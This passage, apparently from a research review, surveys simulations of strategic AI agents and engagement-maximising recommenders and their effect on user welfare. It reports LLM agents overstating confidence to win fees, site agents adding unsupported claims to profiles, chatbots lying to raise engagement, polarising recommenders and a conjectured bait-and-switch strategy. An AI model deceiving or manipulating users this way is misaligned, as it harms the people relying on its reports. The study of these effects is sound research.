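How often agents bluff depends on how much a failure would hurt them. An agent whose reputation would survive a failure bluffs on every hard task, however much weight it gives to later fees. An agent that would lose the next job after a single failure bluffs on every hard task only if it gives the first fee more than 46% of the total weight, and otherwise bluffs on some of them. Agents may also hide their confidence on easy tasks, but only if the user believes that honest agents are a minority and starts to take reports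 to mean the opposite of what they state.

The researchers put gpt-oss-120b, an open language model from OpenAI, in the agent's place without training it. In the prompt, they explained the payoffs, gave the model its true chance of success, and told it that it was a strategic agent whose report need not match the truth. Over about 4,000 trials with varying user beliefs and weights on the first fee, the model reported high confidence on 98% of easy tasks and 56% of hard ones.

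At the highest weight on the first fee, the model bluffed 72% of the time in cases where the theory predicts it would always bluff. This may be because it underestimated the user's willingness to accept a high-confidence report. When the user was certain to accept one, the model put the chance at 68% on average. A model that predicted the user's response more accurately would probably bluff more.

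The 56% rate comes from one model that had an incentive to mislead and something close to permission, so it isn't an estimate of how often deployed assistants bluff. The rate also varied with the wording of the prompt, from 56% to 86% across five versions, and the main results use the version with the lowest rate.

The researchers then gave the model real mathematics questions without telling it how likely it was to be right. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82% and it got 73% of the answers right. Inside the game, its confidence rose to 86% and its accuracy fell to 67%, so a user relying on its stated confidence would have had no warning of the drop. Answers with a stated confidence of at least 90% were right 87% of the time outside the game and 74% inside it. The researchers couldn't tell from the experiment why confidence rose and accuracy fell.

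Agents can also overstate their ability for reasons other than incentives. *EAIR* (2026) describes a simulated company in which language-model agents rate their own ability to win a contract review. One of the honest agents overstated its ability the most, by 0.148 on average, while an agent with an incentive to win the work was off by only 0.001.

### What the bluffing costs the user

Arghal and colleagues compare the user's welfare, meaning the total payoff from both tasks, under four conditions:

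- *No agent.* The user does both tasks alone.
- *Honest agent.* Every report is true.
- *Strategic agent, naive user.* The user takes every report at face value.
- *Strategic agent, sophisticated user.* The user knows how often strategic agents bluff and makes the best decision given that knowledge.

The difference between the first two is the potential gain from delegation. The naive user loses 68% of it.

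The loss is so large because one successful bluff cancels the gain from almost two useful delegations. Delegating an easy task leaves the user 0.25 better off than doing it alone, while delegating a hard one leaves them 0.45 worse off. The table applies the model's average reporting rates to a world in which every agent is strategic. Like the paper, it assumes that strategic agents always bluff in the second round, where they have no future reputation to protect. It also assumes that the sophisticated user knows how many agents are able.

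| Share of agents that are able | No agent | Honest agent | Naive user | Sophisticated user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.10 | **0.54** | 1.00 |
| Half | 1.00 | 1.25 | **0.90** | 1.00 |
| All | 1.00 | 1.40 | 1.26 | 1.26 |

Suppose half the agents are honest and half of each kind are able. The honest ones bring the user a gain of 0.25 and the strategic ones a loss of 0.10, for an average gain of about 0.07, so the user loses roughly 71% of the potential gain. The published figure of 68% comes from the same kind of calculation over 25 combinations of honesty and ability, using the model's reports in each.

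When all agents are strategic, the naive user does worse than with no agent unless at least 64% of the agents are able. In mixed populations, the naive user also does worse than with no agent when able agents are rare, unless honest agents are common. Greater ability helps because it leaves fewer hard tasks to bluff about, but the naive user still loses 36% of the potential gain when every agent is able.

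Teaching users to be sceptical would still leave about 71% of the naive user's loss, because a high-confidence report no longer distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones. The sophisticated user can turn the agent away but can't recover that information. If more than 73% of the strategic agents are able and the user believes that fewer are, the sophisticated user does worse than the naive one, because knowing about the bluffing leads them to reject agents worth hiring.

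The researchers modelled the user with a formula. They also assumed the agent's behaviour in the second round instead of measuring it, and that round accounts for 66% of the naive user's loss. The size of the loss is therefore much less certain than its direction.

Paying the agent only if it completes the task might help, and *MarketBench* (2026) considers contracts of this kind. *Matching Tasks to Agents* (Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2026) shows that under such contracts an agent's incentives depend on the cost of its effort divided by its chance of success. In an invented example where an attempt costs the agent 0.05, it needs a payment of at least 0.06 to want an easy task and 0.33 to want a hard one, so a payment of 0.12 attracts it only to easy tasks. But if an attempt costs the agent almost nothing, even a 15% chance of payment makes it worthwhile to bluff about being able to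 do a task. Someone also has to check whether the task succeeded.

### Websites that rewrite their own descriptions

The chooser may also be software. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare-Enhancing Mechanism Design for Agent Ecosystems*, simulated a search assistant that chooses sources from among 100 websites. It chooses by reading a short profile written by each site's own agent, and sees a site's documents only after choosing it. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) compares this situation to the used-car market, because the buyer sees what a seller advertises but never the seller's true reliability.

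The simulation replayed real search requests from 60 active days. Ninety sites kept their profiles fixed. The other ten had language-model agents that could revise their profiles after each day, based on which requests they had won and whether the assistant's answers had cited them. The agents could add claims supported by past citations or claims with no support at all. The documents stayed the same, so a new profile could make a site more attractive without making it more useful.

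| | Quality of the assistant's choices (0–100) | The ten sites' share of citations |
|---|---|---|
| All profiles fixed | 51.91 | 5.11% |
| Ten sites rewrite | **50.66** | **7.60%** |
| Ten sites rewrite, corrected selection | 52.80 | 7.34% |

Rewriting the profiles raised the ten sites' exposure by 48.6% and lowered the quality of the assistant's choices by 1.25 points. The loss came from requests that none of the ten could answer well, for which the assistant chose them over better sites. The profiles barely changed over the last 20 days, so the market had settled into this worse state.

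Guo and colleagues then changed the selection rule in two ways. If the assistant cited a site for a similar past request, *Credit* adds that request to the site's profile as an example. *Withhold* drops a site that has revised its profile if the assistant has chosen it at least twice for similar requests and never cited it. For a request about the history of golf tourism in Spain, Withhold removed Academia.edu, which had advertised itself for research questions but had repeatedly provided nothing the assistant used. The Guardian took its place because the assistant had cited the newspaper in an earlier answer about Spanish golf courses.

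With both changes, quality rose above the level with fixed profiles, and the ten sites kept about 90% of their extra exposure. Most of the improvement came from Credit, which reached 52.06 on its own, compared with 50.87 for Withhold alone. The rule also lowered the share of unsupported claims in what the sites wrote by 43.8% at the end of the simulation, probably because sites now won more requests on topics where they had something to offer.

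These effects are small and vary between runs. In two repeat runs, rewriting lowered quality by 0.40 and 1.15 points, and it caused no loss when all the agents used a Qwen model. The quality score is another language model's grade of how relevant the chosen sites were, so it is at best a partial measure of user welfare. The ten agents also followed written instructions to seek exposure and had no reinforcement learning to refine their methods.

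### Learning to exaggerate

Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward User-Centered Agentic Recommendation*, tested platforms that learn from reward using a bandit algorithm. Several platforms each offer an item to a user's assistant and choose how much to exaggerate its value. A platform earns a reward only if the assistant picks its item, and the reward is proportional to what the item is really worth to the user.

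If the assistant accepts every description as true, one possible equilibrium is that all platforms claim the highest possible value. The descriptions then contain no information, so the assistant chooses at random. In simulated markets where the platforms learned, users did worse on average than if they had stayed with their original platform, even though better items were available elsewhere.

The remedy resembles Guo and colleagues' use of past results. The assistant keeps a running estimate of how much each platform has exaggerated to this user, and subtracts it from the platform's next claim. If a platform always claims 1 for items worth 0.6, and each purchase moves the estimate a fifth of the way towards the true gap of 0.4, the assistant subtracts 0.08 after one purchase and 0.36 after ten. The platform gains less and less if it keeps exaggerating.

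By the end of the simulation, this correction left the average user 0.048 better off than on their original platform, on a scale from 0 to 1, though about a third of users were still worse off. In a market built from Amazon product data, users did better with the correction than by believing every claim, but the researchers couldn't tell whether they were better or worse off overall than on their original platform. Part of the difficulty is that users learn about a platform only by buying from it, so the number of purchases they need grows in proportion to the number of platforms. *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) also found that giving shopping agents more options could reduce consumers' welfare.

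Reputation had much less effect in a market where customers can't judge what they have bought. In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026), GPT-5.1 played both experts and customers. Each customer has a big or a small problem and doesn't know which. A cheap treatment fixes only small problems, an expensive one fixes both, and an expert earns nothing unless a customer chooses it. Experts given no objective, or told to pursue their own profit, kept cheating customers over 16 rounds. Letting customers recognise experts from earlier rounds changed little, because they mostly looked for low prices and gave little weight to the incentives those prices created for experts.

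Fraud nearly disappeared when the experts were instructed to care about total welfare. Instructing them to avoid unequal outcomes also ended most of it, although those experts often provided more treatment than a customer needed. In this market, changing the experts' objective protected customers better than letting customers punish them.

Even when agents do not exaggerate, how often users choose an agent is a poor measure of its quality, because early luck and the order of arrival can decide which agent people come to use. Kim, Salemi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation of Agents under Simulated AI Marketplace Dynamics*, simulated ten users who moved towards whichever chatbots had answered their factual questions correctly. Llama 3.3 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored almost the same on the full set of questions (27.7 and 27.6), but after DeepSeek joined the market halfway through, it received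 12.0% of the questions and Llama received 4.6%.

### A person, a machine and the world outside

Repeatedly choosing to use an AI system can lead to dependence on it. *Can We Tell if ChatGPT is a Parasite?* (Hu-Bolz and Stovold, 2025) describes how this might happen to someone trying to complete a task in the physical world. The person can look at their surroundings or ask an AI system, which takes less effort but is less reliable. The system learns about those surroundings only from the person's prompts. The more the person asks, the worse they become at looking for themselves, which makes looking more tiring and asking more attractive. Hu-Bolz and Stovold call the relationship parasitic if the system gains information while the person loses the ability to work without it.

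They represent this as a game with three players: the person, the machine and the environment. Each has two possible states. The person knows the task well or doesn't, the machine is strong or weak, and the environment is complex or simple. Formulas set the probability of each player's next state, given the current states.

In the simulation, only the person has a reward and learns, using Q-learning. The machine follows a fixed rule, so the simulation doesn't model an engagement maximiser or show that a machine would learn to become a parasite.

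Hu-Bolz and Stovold look for parasitism using *transfer entropy*, which measures how much one player's past helps predict another's next state. With one choice of settings, the person strongly influenced the machine while the machine had almost no influence on the person, a pattern they interpret as parasitic. But a dictation program that adapts to its owner's voice would produce the same pattern without harming anyone. They also set the machine's influence on the person close to zero to get this result, so these settings poorly represent a person who can't manage without the machine.

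### A population of experts and casual users

Hu-Bolz and Stovold (2026), in *Parasitic Masquerade*, extend the idea to a population with four groups: expert users, casual users, cooperative machines and extractive machines. Each person has a knowledge level between 0 and 1, and each machine has a cooperation level on the same scale. The model penalises people for mental effort, and the penalty shrinks as they learn. With one of the paper's settings, the penalty for the same effort is more than twice as large for a person with knowledge of 0.07 as for a person with 0.85.

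A machine's cost function has three terms. The first two increase with the machine's effort and with its difference from the other machines. The third is subtracted, and the paper describes it as a reward for obtaining information about the environment from people. That description fits the formula loosely. The subtracted term grows with the squared gap between the machine's level of cooperation and the signal it receives from people, so a machine can gain by moving away from that signal in either direction. The cost function doesn't include time spent, return visits or approval.

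The agents' behaviour in this population comes from a numerical solver, not reinforcement learning. The solver looks for a pattern of behaviour in which everyone does the best they can, given what the others do. Hu-Bolz and Stovold set the strength of extraction in advance and list as an open question whether it could emerge by itself. Neither of their models uses human data.

They define a *parasitism index* that combines extraction and reliance to track how parasitic the relationship has become. Extraction is the strength of the signal flowing from people to machines. Reliance is the machines' share of the total influence that machines and other people have on a person. If machines contribute 0.35 and other people 0.10, reliance is 0.35/0.45, or 78%.

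In the parasitic scenario, machines influence casual users more, experts influence them less, and the information they receive is noisier. These users seem to do well by ordinary measures. They put in intense effort at first, and most end up with high knowledge. People's average uncertainty about the environment falls to 3.10, compared with 3.36 in the healthy scenario, on a scale where 3.91 means complete ignorance. A company that tested only its users' knowledge would conclude that the product was teaching them.

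Removing people's influence on machines and solving the model again changes the machines' behaviour far more in the parasitic scenario, which means that they had been drawing more from people there. The casual users had also bunched together at similar knowledge levels and stopped making any effort well before the end.

Hu-Bolz and Stovold conclude that the casual users have learned what the machines dictate and not what they would have found out for themselves. Their equations don't fully support this. In the model, people's beliefs move towards the truth whenever they act, whatever prompted the action, so the casual users do become better informed by the model's measure. To show harm, the model would need to track what people can still do once the machine is removed. It is still true that a test of knowledge can't distinguish a person who has learned from one who is relying on a machine.

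The model also has two equilibria under identical settings. Casual users who start with high knowledge keep it, while those who start near zero can remain there because thinking takes too much effort for them to begin. If their information becomes more variable, a few of them start thinking by chance. Thinking then becomes easier for them, and the machines' influence raises their knowledge further. Once the variability passes a critical level, the whole group jumps to high knowledge and close dependence on machines.

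Hu-Bolz and Stovold describe this tipping point as the destruction of the healthy equilibrium, but they also suggest using varied information to get people past their initial inertia, provided that someone monitors the information flow for signs of parasitism. Whether the jump is good for users depends on how one weighs their knowledge against their dependence, and the model assigns no value to independence.

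## Engagement maximisers compared with cooperative and adversarial agents

An agent can leave people better off than they would be without it, yet help them less than another agent would have. Any verdict on an engagement maximiser therefore depends on which baseline it is compared with. A cooperative baseline helps show how much good an agent could do in the same simulated world, an adversarial baseline how much harm it could do, and a neutral baseline whether users would be better off with no agent.

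*Sweet Little Lies* (2026) models an emotional-support chatbot that earns a reward whenever the user engages with it. Suppose a user needs support with probability 0.3, and engages only if they think the probability is at least 0.6. The user gains 0.4 by engaging when they need support, gains 0.6 by staying away when they don't, and otherwise gains nothing. The chatbot's best strategy is to tell everyone who needs support, and about 29% of those who don't, that they need it. If it lied any more often, the user would stop believing it.

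| What the chatbot does | Payoff to a user who knows how often it lies | Payoff to a user who believes everything |
|---|---|---|
| Minimises the user's payoff | 0.42 | 0 |
| Maximises engagement | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| Nothing | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| Always tells the truth | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The paper covers the first kind of user and concludes that the deception increases engagement without reducing the user's payoff. That is true compared with having no chatbot, but a truthful chatbot would have left this user 0.12 better off, and the engagement maximiser provides none of that gain. Even a chatbot built to harm this user couldn't leave them worse off, because the user can always ignore it. The last column applies the same payoffs to a more trusting user, who would be much better off without the engagement maximiser.

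### What makes a comparison fair

*Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior* (2026) simulates travellers because nobody can observe what a user on a live platform would have experienced without the recommender.

A researcher can attribute a difference in outcomes to the agents' objectives only if everything else is equal. A cooperative agent that observes users' satisfaction may outperform an engagement maximiser that observes only clicks simply because it has more information. The agents also need the same options. The welfare-oriented travel recommenders can decline to recommend anything, so if the conventional ones can't, part of any advantage may come from the extra option. A researcher could check this by giving an engagement maximiser the same option and seeing whether it ever uses it.

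Limiting how many actions simulated users can take also affects measured engagement. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) compared curated and chronological feeds, with language models playing the users. Curated feeds increased engagement, but the simulation's action limit hid part of the effect. If users would take 30 actions on one feed and 20 on another, a limit of 15 makes engagement look identical on both.

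Unequal training is probably the easiest problem to miss. If the cooperative agent has learned its task well and the engagement maximiser hasn't, the engagement maximiser may look safer or more harmful than it would if both were equally well trained.

A cooperative baseline doesn't have to be an agent. *Balancing Benefits and Risks* (2025), a simulation of social media addiction, uses the best policy available to the user as the standard for what was attainable.

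### A society of cooperators and defectors

*Modelling the Recommender Alignment Problem* (Carvalho, 2022) uses all three kinds of baseline in one small simulated society. The fullest results are in Carvalho's 2021 master's thesis of the same title.

The users form a network, and each plays the Prisoner's Dilemma with every neighbour. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get nothing. When a defector meets a cooperator, the defector gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. A user with 30 neighbours, half of them cooperators, therefore earns 0 by cooperating and 30 by defecting. Defecting always earns the individual more, although the society does best when everyone cooperates.

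At each step, the simulation picks a user and one of that user's neighbours at random. In the main experiments, two kinds of update are equally likely:

- *Copying.* The user may adopt the neighbour's strategy.
- *Changing partners.* If the neighbour is a defector, the user may ask to replace them, and the recommender chooses the new partner. Users who are tied to a cooperator keep the tie.

The probability of copying is

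$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(f_B-f_A)}}$$

where f_A is the user's total payoff, f_B is the neighbour's, and β sets how strongly the difference matters. In the larger networks β is 0.005, so a user copies a neighbour who is 30 points ahead only 54% of the time. Strategies spread slowly and with a lot of chance.

Engagement is the number of requests for new partners. Welfare is the share of users who cooperate at the end. Carvalho first tested five fixed rules:

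- GOOD recommends a random cooperator.
- BAD recommends a random defector.
- RANDOM recommends any user.
- FAIR recommends cooperators to cooperators and defectors to defectors.
- The local rule has no central recommender, and the user moves to a neighbour of the person they are leaving.

GOOD is the cooperative baseline, BAD is the adversarial one, and RANDOM and the local rule are neutral. The society moved towards cooperation fastest under GOOD, followed by RANDOM, FAIR, the local rule and BAD. Carvalho had expected FAIR to do better, since it rewards cooperators with good partners and punishes defectors with bad ones. FAIR may have done worse than expected because it separates the two groups and leaves defectors with no cooperators to copy, but Carvalho didn't test this.

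BAD produced the most requests per opportunity and GOOD the fewest. Only users with a defecting neighbour ask for a new partner, so a recommender that finds everyone a cooperative partner gets no more requests. A dating app similarly loses users if happy couples delete it.

### Training one agent for engagement and another for cooperation

Carvalho then trained recommenders with proximal policy optimization, a standard reinforcement learning method, rewarding some for the final number of cooperators and others for the total number of requests. The table compares the best result for each reward, including results from agents trained on a network of a different size, with a neutral baseline in which users never get a new partner.

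| Users | Trained for cooperation | Trained for engagement | No new partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% cooperate, 27 requests | 15% cooperate, 50 requests | 8% cooperate, 48 requests |
| 30 | 74% cooperate, 482 requests | **51% cooperate, 577 requests** | 0% cooperate, 304 requests |
| 100 | 89% cooperate, 1,971 requests | 3% cooperate, 5,050 requests | 0% cooperate, 3,262 requests |

The cooperative agent always left the society better off, but with 30 users, the engagement maximiser also did far better than no recommender. Runs usually end with everyone using the same strategy, so 51% cooperation means roughly even odds of full cooperation rather than a society split in half.

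Run length explains this exception. A run stops once all the users have the same strategy. With no new partners, everyone was defecting after an average of 474 steps. The engagement maximiser recommended cooperators 90% of the time, which kept both strategies in use for 1,510 steps. Requests fell from 64 to 38 per hundred steps, but the run lasted three times as long. Carvalho writes that the policy that maximises requests promotes whatever will "prevent the system from converging".

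This depends on the stopping rule. Without it, an engagement maximiser would have much more reason to spread defection, because nobody is ever satisfied in a society where everyone defects, so requests would continue forever.

The engagement maximiser trained on 30 users behaved very differently when Carvalho moved it to a network of 100. There, 89% of users ended up cooperating and requests fell to 1,859. It was about as good for users as the agent trained for cooperation, but one of the worst at maximising engagement. A company that tested a recommender in a small simulation could therefore overestimate or underestimate its effects on a large platform.

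The two objectives weren't trained in the same way. In networks of 100 or more, Carvalho gave extra reward for partial progress towards cooperation. The data the agent receives also shows cooperation but not the number of requests so far, which Carvalho suspected made engagement harder to learn. An agent trained for engagement directly on 100 users got 3,331 requests, fewer than the 4,118 from recommending people at random. The figure of 5,050 came from an agent trained on 10 users. The thesis reports no trained engagement maximiser with 500 users.

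Carvalho also criticised the premise that people look for recommendations only when they are dissatisfied. Someone who has just enjoyed a novel may want another by the same author. The more often satisfied users asked for recommendations, the weaker the conflict between engagement and welfare would be.

### Letting users choose their recommender

In the next experiment, 1,000 users could switch recommenders. From time to time, a user compared payoffs with a random neighbour and might adopt the neighbour's recommender. Each recommender could suggest only its own users as partners.

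Carvalho used simple rules because the networks were too large to train policies on. GOOD represented the aligned recommender, and RANDOM represented the engagement maximiser because it had produced the most requests of any rule. RANDOM had also served as the neutral baseline earlier. The figures for mixed populations are averages over 30 runs.

| Population at the start | Final share cooperating | Total requests | Requests per 100 steps | Final share of the starting majority |
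|---|---|---|---|---|
| All aligned | **0.52** | 34,542 | 35 | |
| All engagement | **0.06** | 71,487 | 72 | |
| All local rule | **0.00** | 33,934 | 64 | |
| 90% local, 10% engagement | 0.00 | 39,301 | 66 | 93% |
| 90% local, 10% aligned | 0.36 | 225,245 | 41 | 43% |
| 90% engagement, 10% aligned | **0.47** | 417,636 | 42 | 44% |
| 90% local, 10% split among the other four rules | 0.43 | 277,428 | 41 | 23% |

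The aligned recommender grew from 10% of the population to more than half, whether it started among users of the local rule or of the engagement maximiser. The engagement maximiser shrank from 10% to about 7% when it competed with the local rule. According to a table caption in both versions of the work, users adopted both recommenders over the local rule, but the figures and the main text contradict this.

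In the mixed populations, an aligned recommender entering an engagement majority led to almost six times as many total requests as the engagement maximiser produced alone, because those runs lasted about 990,000 steps on average, compared with 100,000. The engagement maximiser alone produced the most requests per step. The difference in run length also affects the comparison of 0.52 with 0.47, since every all-aligned run reached the time limit before the society had settled.

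Carvalho concludes that competition generally makes this society better off. The benefit depends on users having a good alternative to switch to, since competition between the engagement maximiser and the local rule ended with no cooperators. It also depends on how users switch. They copy neighbours who are doing well in life, so the market rewards welfare directly. If they had copied the neighbours who used a recommender most, it might have rewarded engagement instead.

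### Bait and switch

The engagement maximiser in this experiment followed a fixed rule, so it couldn't change its behaviour as it grew. Carvalho suggests that an agent trained under competition might learn a "bait-and-switch" strategy, treating users well while it was trying to spread, then exploiting them once it was dominant and leaving had become difficult. Carvalho lists this as future work, and neither the thesis nor the later paper contains an experiment in which an agent learns it.

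A platform can have an incentive to treat users well at first and exploit them once they are less likely to leave. Suppose it earns 1 unit per user per step when it treats users well, and none of them leave. If it exploits them, it earns 2, but some leave for good at each step. With a discount factor of 0.9, a well-treated user is worth 10 in total. While the platform is small and has many rivals, perhaps 30% of exploited users would leave at each step, making each worth only 5.4. Once everyone's friends are on the platform, perhaps only 5% would leave, and an exploited user would be worth 13.8. Exploitation is worth more whenever the rate of leaving is below about 11%. An audit during the early phase would find a recommender that served its users well, even though the agent's objective is the same throughout.

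In Calvano and colleagues' model, friction protected users because a platform that lost them couldn't easily win them back. Network effects create friction that instead makes it harder for users to leave, which gives the platform less reason to treat them well. To learn a bait-and-switch strategy, an agent would also need a horizon long enough to benefit from the takeover, and information about its market share or how readily users leave.

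### A click maximiser beside deliberate manipulators

*Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (Sparr, 2022) built a different kind of adversarial baseline by rewarding agents for pushing users towards chosen political views. The thesis extends the idea of Kasirzadeh and Evans's political feed. Each user's belief is a number between −1 and 1, and articles come in seven categories from far left to far right. Articles close to a user's belief pull the belief towards them, while very distant ones push it away. The effect grows as the user clicks more, on the assumption that people come to trust a platform they use. Users who rarely see anything worth clicking become dissatisfied and may leave.

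Sparr tested five agents on the same 1,000 simulated users, with up to 500 recommendations each:

| Name in the thesis | How it chooses | Share of articles clicked | Share of users who left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | At random | 17% | 100% |
| Baseline | Tries various categories 25 times, then repeats the most clicked | 61% | 20% |
| No Manipulation | Trained on all clicks | 60% | **15%** |
| Polarization | Trained on clicks on far-left and far-right articles | 59% | **18%** |
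| Depolarization | Trained on clicks on moderate articles | 51% | 23% |

The agents' names are misleading. "No Manipulation" is the reinforcement learning agent that maximises engagement, with a reward of +1 for each click and −1 if the user leaves. "Baseline" is a handwritten rule with much the same aim.

The polarising agent moved users to the two ends of the political scale, around −0.8 and 0.8, while getting almost as many clicks as the engagement maximiser. Sparr regards the manipulators' lower engagement as a strong argument against deploying them. The argument is stronger for the depolarising agent, whose click rate was nine percentage points lower, than for the polarising agent, whose rate was only one point lower. A company that tracked only clicks and departures would have had little reason to suspect the polarising agent.

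The manipulation also harmed centrist users more than the averages show. Nearly half of them left under the polarising agent, compared with 18% of users overall. The agent took longest to move them to an extreme, and it showed them many articles they disliked in the process.

The engagement maximiser had a less drastic effect. It gathered users around −0.5 and 0.25, close to the two peaks of the original population, and left fewer people with extreme views. Sparr notes that one could still call this an increase in polarisation, because the average distance between users grew. In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, by contrast, an agent rewarded only for clicks learned to polarise users, probably because polarised users clicked more often. In Sparr's simulation, users click on articles that match their views, whatever those views are, so an agent gains little by changing them.

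The polarising agent also learned a small-scale bait and switch. It built trust with mildly left-wing or right-wing users by showing them articles they already agreed with, then showed them more extreme ones. This doesn't confirm Carvalho's conjecture about competing platforms, because the agent dealt with one user at a time and its reward favoured extreme content.

The comparison has weaknesses. Sparr trained the manipulators for 1,000,000 episodes and the engagement maximiser for 150,000 iterations, by which point it had stopped improving. Random recommendations, the neutral baseline, barely changed users' beliefs, but they also drove away every user within 80 steps, so they had far less time to influence people than the other agents had. The thesis has no separate measure of welfare. Calling the depolarising agent cooperative would assume that people are better off with moderate views,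 and the simulation can't establish that.

### Chatbot styles in a simulated classroom

More recently, Tamai and Dan (2026), in *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom*, simulated 20 students who chat, quarrel and sometimes confide in one another. They compared seven conditions. In six, a stressed student could instead consult a chatbot, which had a different style in each condition. The seventh had no chatbot. A second language model decided how each chatbot conversation changed the student's stress, happiness, self-reliance, sociability and dependence on AI. They repeated the main comparison in ten separate classrooms over 50 simulated days.

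| Style | Consistent differences from having no chatbot |
|---|---|
| Affirms everything | Less self-reliance, more dependence |
| Offers solutions | None |
| Only listens | More stress, less happiness, more students who stop attending |
| Tells students to face reality | More stress, less happiness, more students who stop attending |
| Stirs up anger | All of the above |
| Blames the student | More stress, less happiness, more students who stop attending |

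The affirming style is closest to a sycophantic chatbot, and the blaming and inciting styles are the adversarial baselines. The solution-oriented style is the most plausible cooperative one, but it did no better than the neutral baseline. The style that sent students away from the chatbot made them worse off, so discouraging use isn't automatically good for users.

In the original runs, the affirming chatbot seemed to reduce stress slightly, but this reversed when the researchers scaled down the effect of every chatbot conversation. The students would otherwise have spent some of that time confiding in friends, which lowers stress in this simulation. A neutral baseline has to include whatever the agent displaces, because a student comforted by a chatbot may still be worse off if a friend would have comforted them more.

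The rules also favour having no chatbot on the measure of self-reliance. Confiding in a friend, making up after a quarrel and keeping a worry to oneself all increase self-reliance, so it can never fall without a chatbot. Tamai and Dan set the chatbot's styles with written prompts that they describe as extreme caricatures, and no agent learned to maximise anything. Their results are therefore evidence about how a flattering chatbot might affect a group, but provide little evidence about whether engagement training would produce one.

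### When engagement does worse than chance

All these comparisons keep the available content fixed. On a real platform, creators change what they make in response to the ranking. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) proves that once creators have adapted, ranking by engagement can leave users worse off than random recommendations would.

In their model, each creator chooses how much quality k and how many gaming tricks g, such as clickbait, to put into a piece of content. In one version, the engagement it generates and the benefit to the user are

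$$\text{engagement}=k+g\qquad\text{and}\qquad\text{benefit}=k-\frac{g}{t}+\alpha$$

where t is the user's tolerance for tricks and α is the benefit from content that took no effort. Quality costs creators more than tricks do. Users won't consume anything with a negative benefit, so the platform picks the highest-ranked content from whatever is left.

Take two creators, free tricks, α = 1 and t = 5. A creator who invests 0.5 in quality can add tricks up to 7.5 before users walk away. Any creator who adds fewer will lose to a rival who doesn't hold back, so both go to the limit. The model's equilibrium then gives these averages:

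| The platform ranks by | Quality of what the user sees | Tricks | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement | 0.67 | 8.33 | **0** |
| Quality alone | 0.67 | 0 | **1.67** |
| Nothing (random) | 0 | 0 | **1** |

Engagement ranking motivates creators to make better content, but the tricks they add cancel out the whole improvement for users. Under random ranking, creators make no effort, and the user keeps the basic benefit of 1. The theorem holds when all users have the same tolerance, α is positive and tricks take less effort than quality. If α is zero or negative, users get no benefit under either ranking.

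Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with two kinds of user in which engagement ranking leaves users better off than random recommendations would, and others in which it leaves them worse off. Engagement ranking can even produce less engagement overall than ranking by quality would. This happens when there are enough groups with sufficiently different tolerances, because each creator then aims at a small group and invests little. Platforms can't observe quality directly, so ranking by quality is an idealised cooperative baseline.

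Users in the model judge content correctly before they consume it, so their utility never falls below zero. Real clickbait works because people can't do this, so the model may understate the harm. In survey data from 1,730 Twitter users, Immorlica and colleagues found that angrier tweets tended to have more favourites. This fits their prediction that tricks and quality are positively correlated, but the correlation was only 0.13 in the engagement-based feed, and favourites are a doubtful measure of quality.

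Yao, Li and colleagues (2023), in *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?*, reach a much more optimistic conclusion. They compare the best total welfare that creators could provide with the worst that competition could lead to. When the platform shows each user the K most relevant items, the ratio of the best to the worst is at most 1 plus a term that shrinks in proportion to 1/log K. Users therefore lose less welfare to competition as the list gets longer, though the improvement is slow.

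The two results are compatible because they treat engagement differently. Yao, Li and colleagues reward creators in proportion to how much users benefit, and call this engagement. In their model, creators cannot raise engagement while lowering welfare. Their result also requires users' choices to be somewhat random. So competition among creators can serve users well if the reward tracks users' welfare, and the theorem about random recommendations describes one way it may not.

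The websites in Guo and colleagues' simulation are a recent parallel, because exposure was their agents' only objective. Those agents couldn't see rival profiles or the assistant's selection rule, whereas Immorlica and colleagues' creators know the ranking and the mix of users. The assistant's choices still got worse, which suggests that creators don't need to understand a ranking fully to exploit it.

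### The simulations side by side

Few studies have used all three kinds of baseline, and those that omit one support narrower claims. Without a neutral baseline, for example, researchers can show that one recommender is safer than another but not that either is better than no recommender.

| Simulation | Agent's objective | Compared with | Measure of welfare | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krueger and colleagues (2020) | Accurate click predictions, with selection among learners | The same learners without selection | None; changes in audience and interests | Selection increased both changes |
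| Carvalho (2022) | Requests for new partners | Agents trained for cooperation; GOOD, BAD, RANDOM, FAIR and local rules | Share of users who cooperate | Worse than the cooperative agent; far better than no recommender with 30 users |
| Sparr (2022) | Clicks | Random, simple rule, polarising and depolarising agents | None; changes in belief | Little extremism, but almost the same click rate as the polarising agent |
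| Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) | Value by current preferences | Myopic and penalised agents | Current, initial and uninfluenced preferences | Best by current preferences, worst by the other two |
| Farquhar and colleagues (2022) | Accurate predictions without credit for changing interests | Ordinary training; random recommendations | None; drift in interests | Slower drift, little loss of accuracy |
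| Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023) | Clicks | Random choice; simple rule | None; polarisation | Learned to polarise, with about as many clicks as the simple rule |
| Saig and Rosenfeld (2023) | Long-term use | No breaks; fixed limit on use | None; assumed to follow long-term use | Personalised breaks raised use by 5.98% |
| Williams and colleagues (2024) | Simulated users' ratings | Original model; safety data; filtered training | Harmfulness of replies | Learned to target the vulnerable 2% |
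| El and Zou (2025) | Being the audience's choice | Untrained models | Honesty and safety of messages | Dishonesty rose in most cases, often slightly |
| Arghal and colleagues (2026) | Fees for tasks | No agent; honest agent | User's total payoff | Trusting users lost 68% of the possible gain |
| Guo and colleagues (2026) | Exposure | Fixed profiles; corrected selection | Relevance of the chosen sites | Slightly worse choices until the selection rule changed |
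| Zheng and colleagues (2026) | Value of the items users choose | Staying with one platform; corrected claims | Value to the user | Exaggeration left users worse off than staying put |
| Livella and colleagues (2026) | Accepted recommendations | Paired recommenders that also discourage long use | Departure from the user's best long-run policy | Pairing reduced compulsive use |
| Tamai and Dan (2026) | None; prompted styles | No chatbot; six styles | Stress, happiness, self-reliance and dependence | Affirmation lowered self-reliance; offering solutions made no consistent difference |

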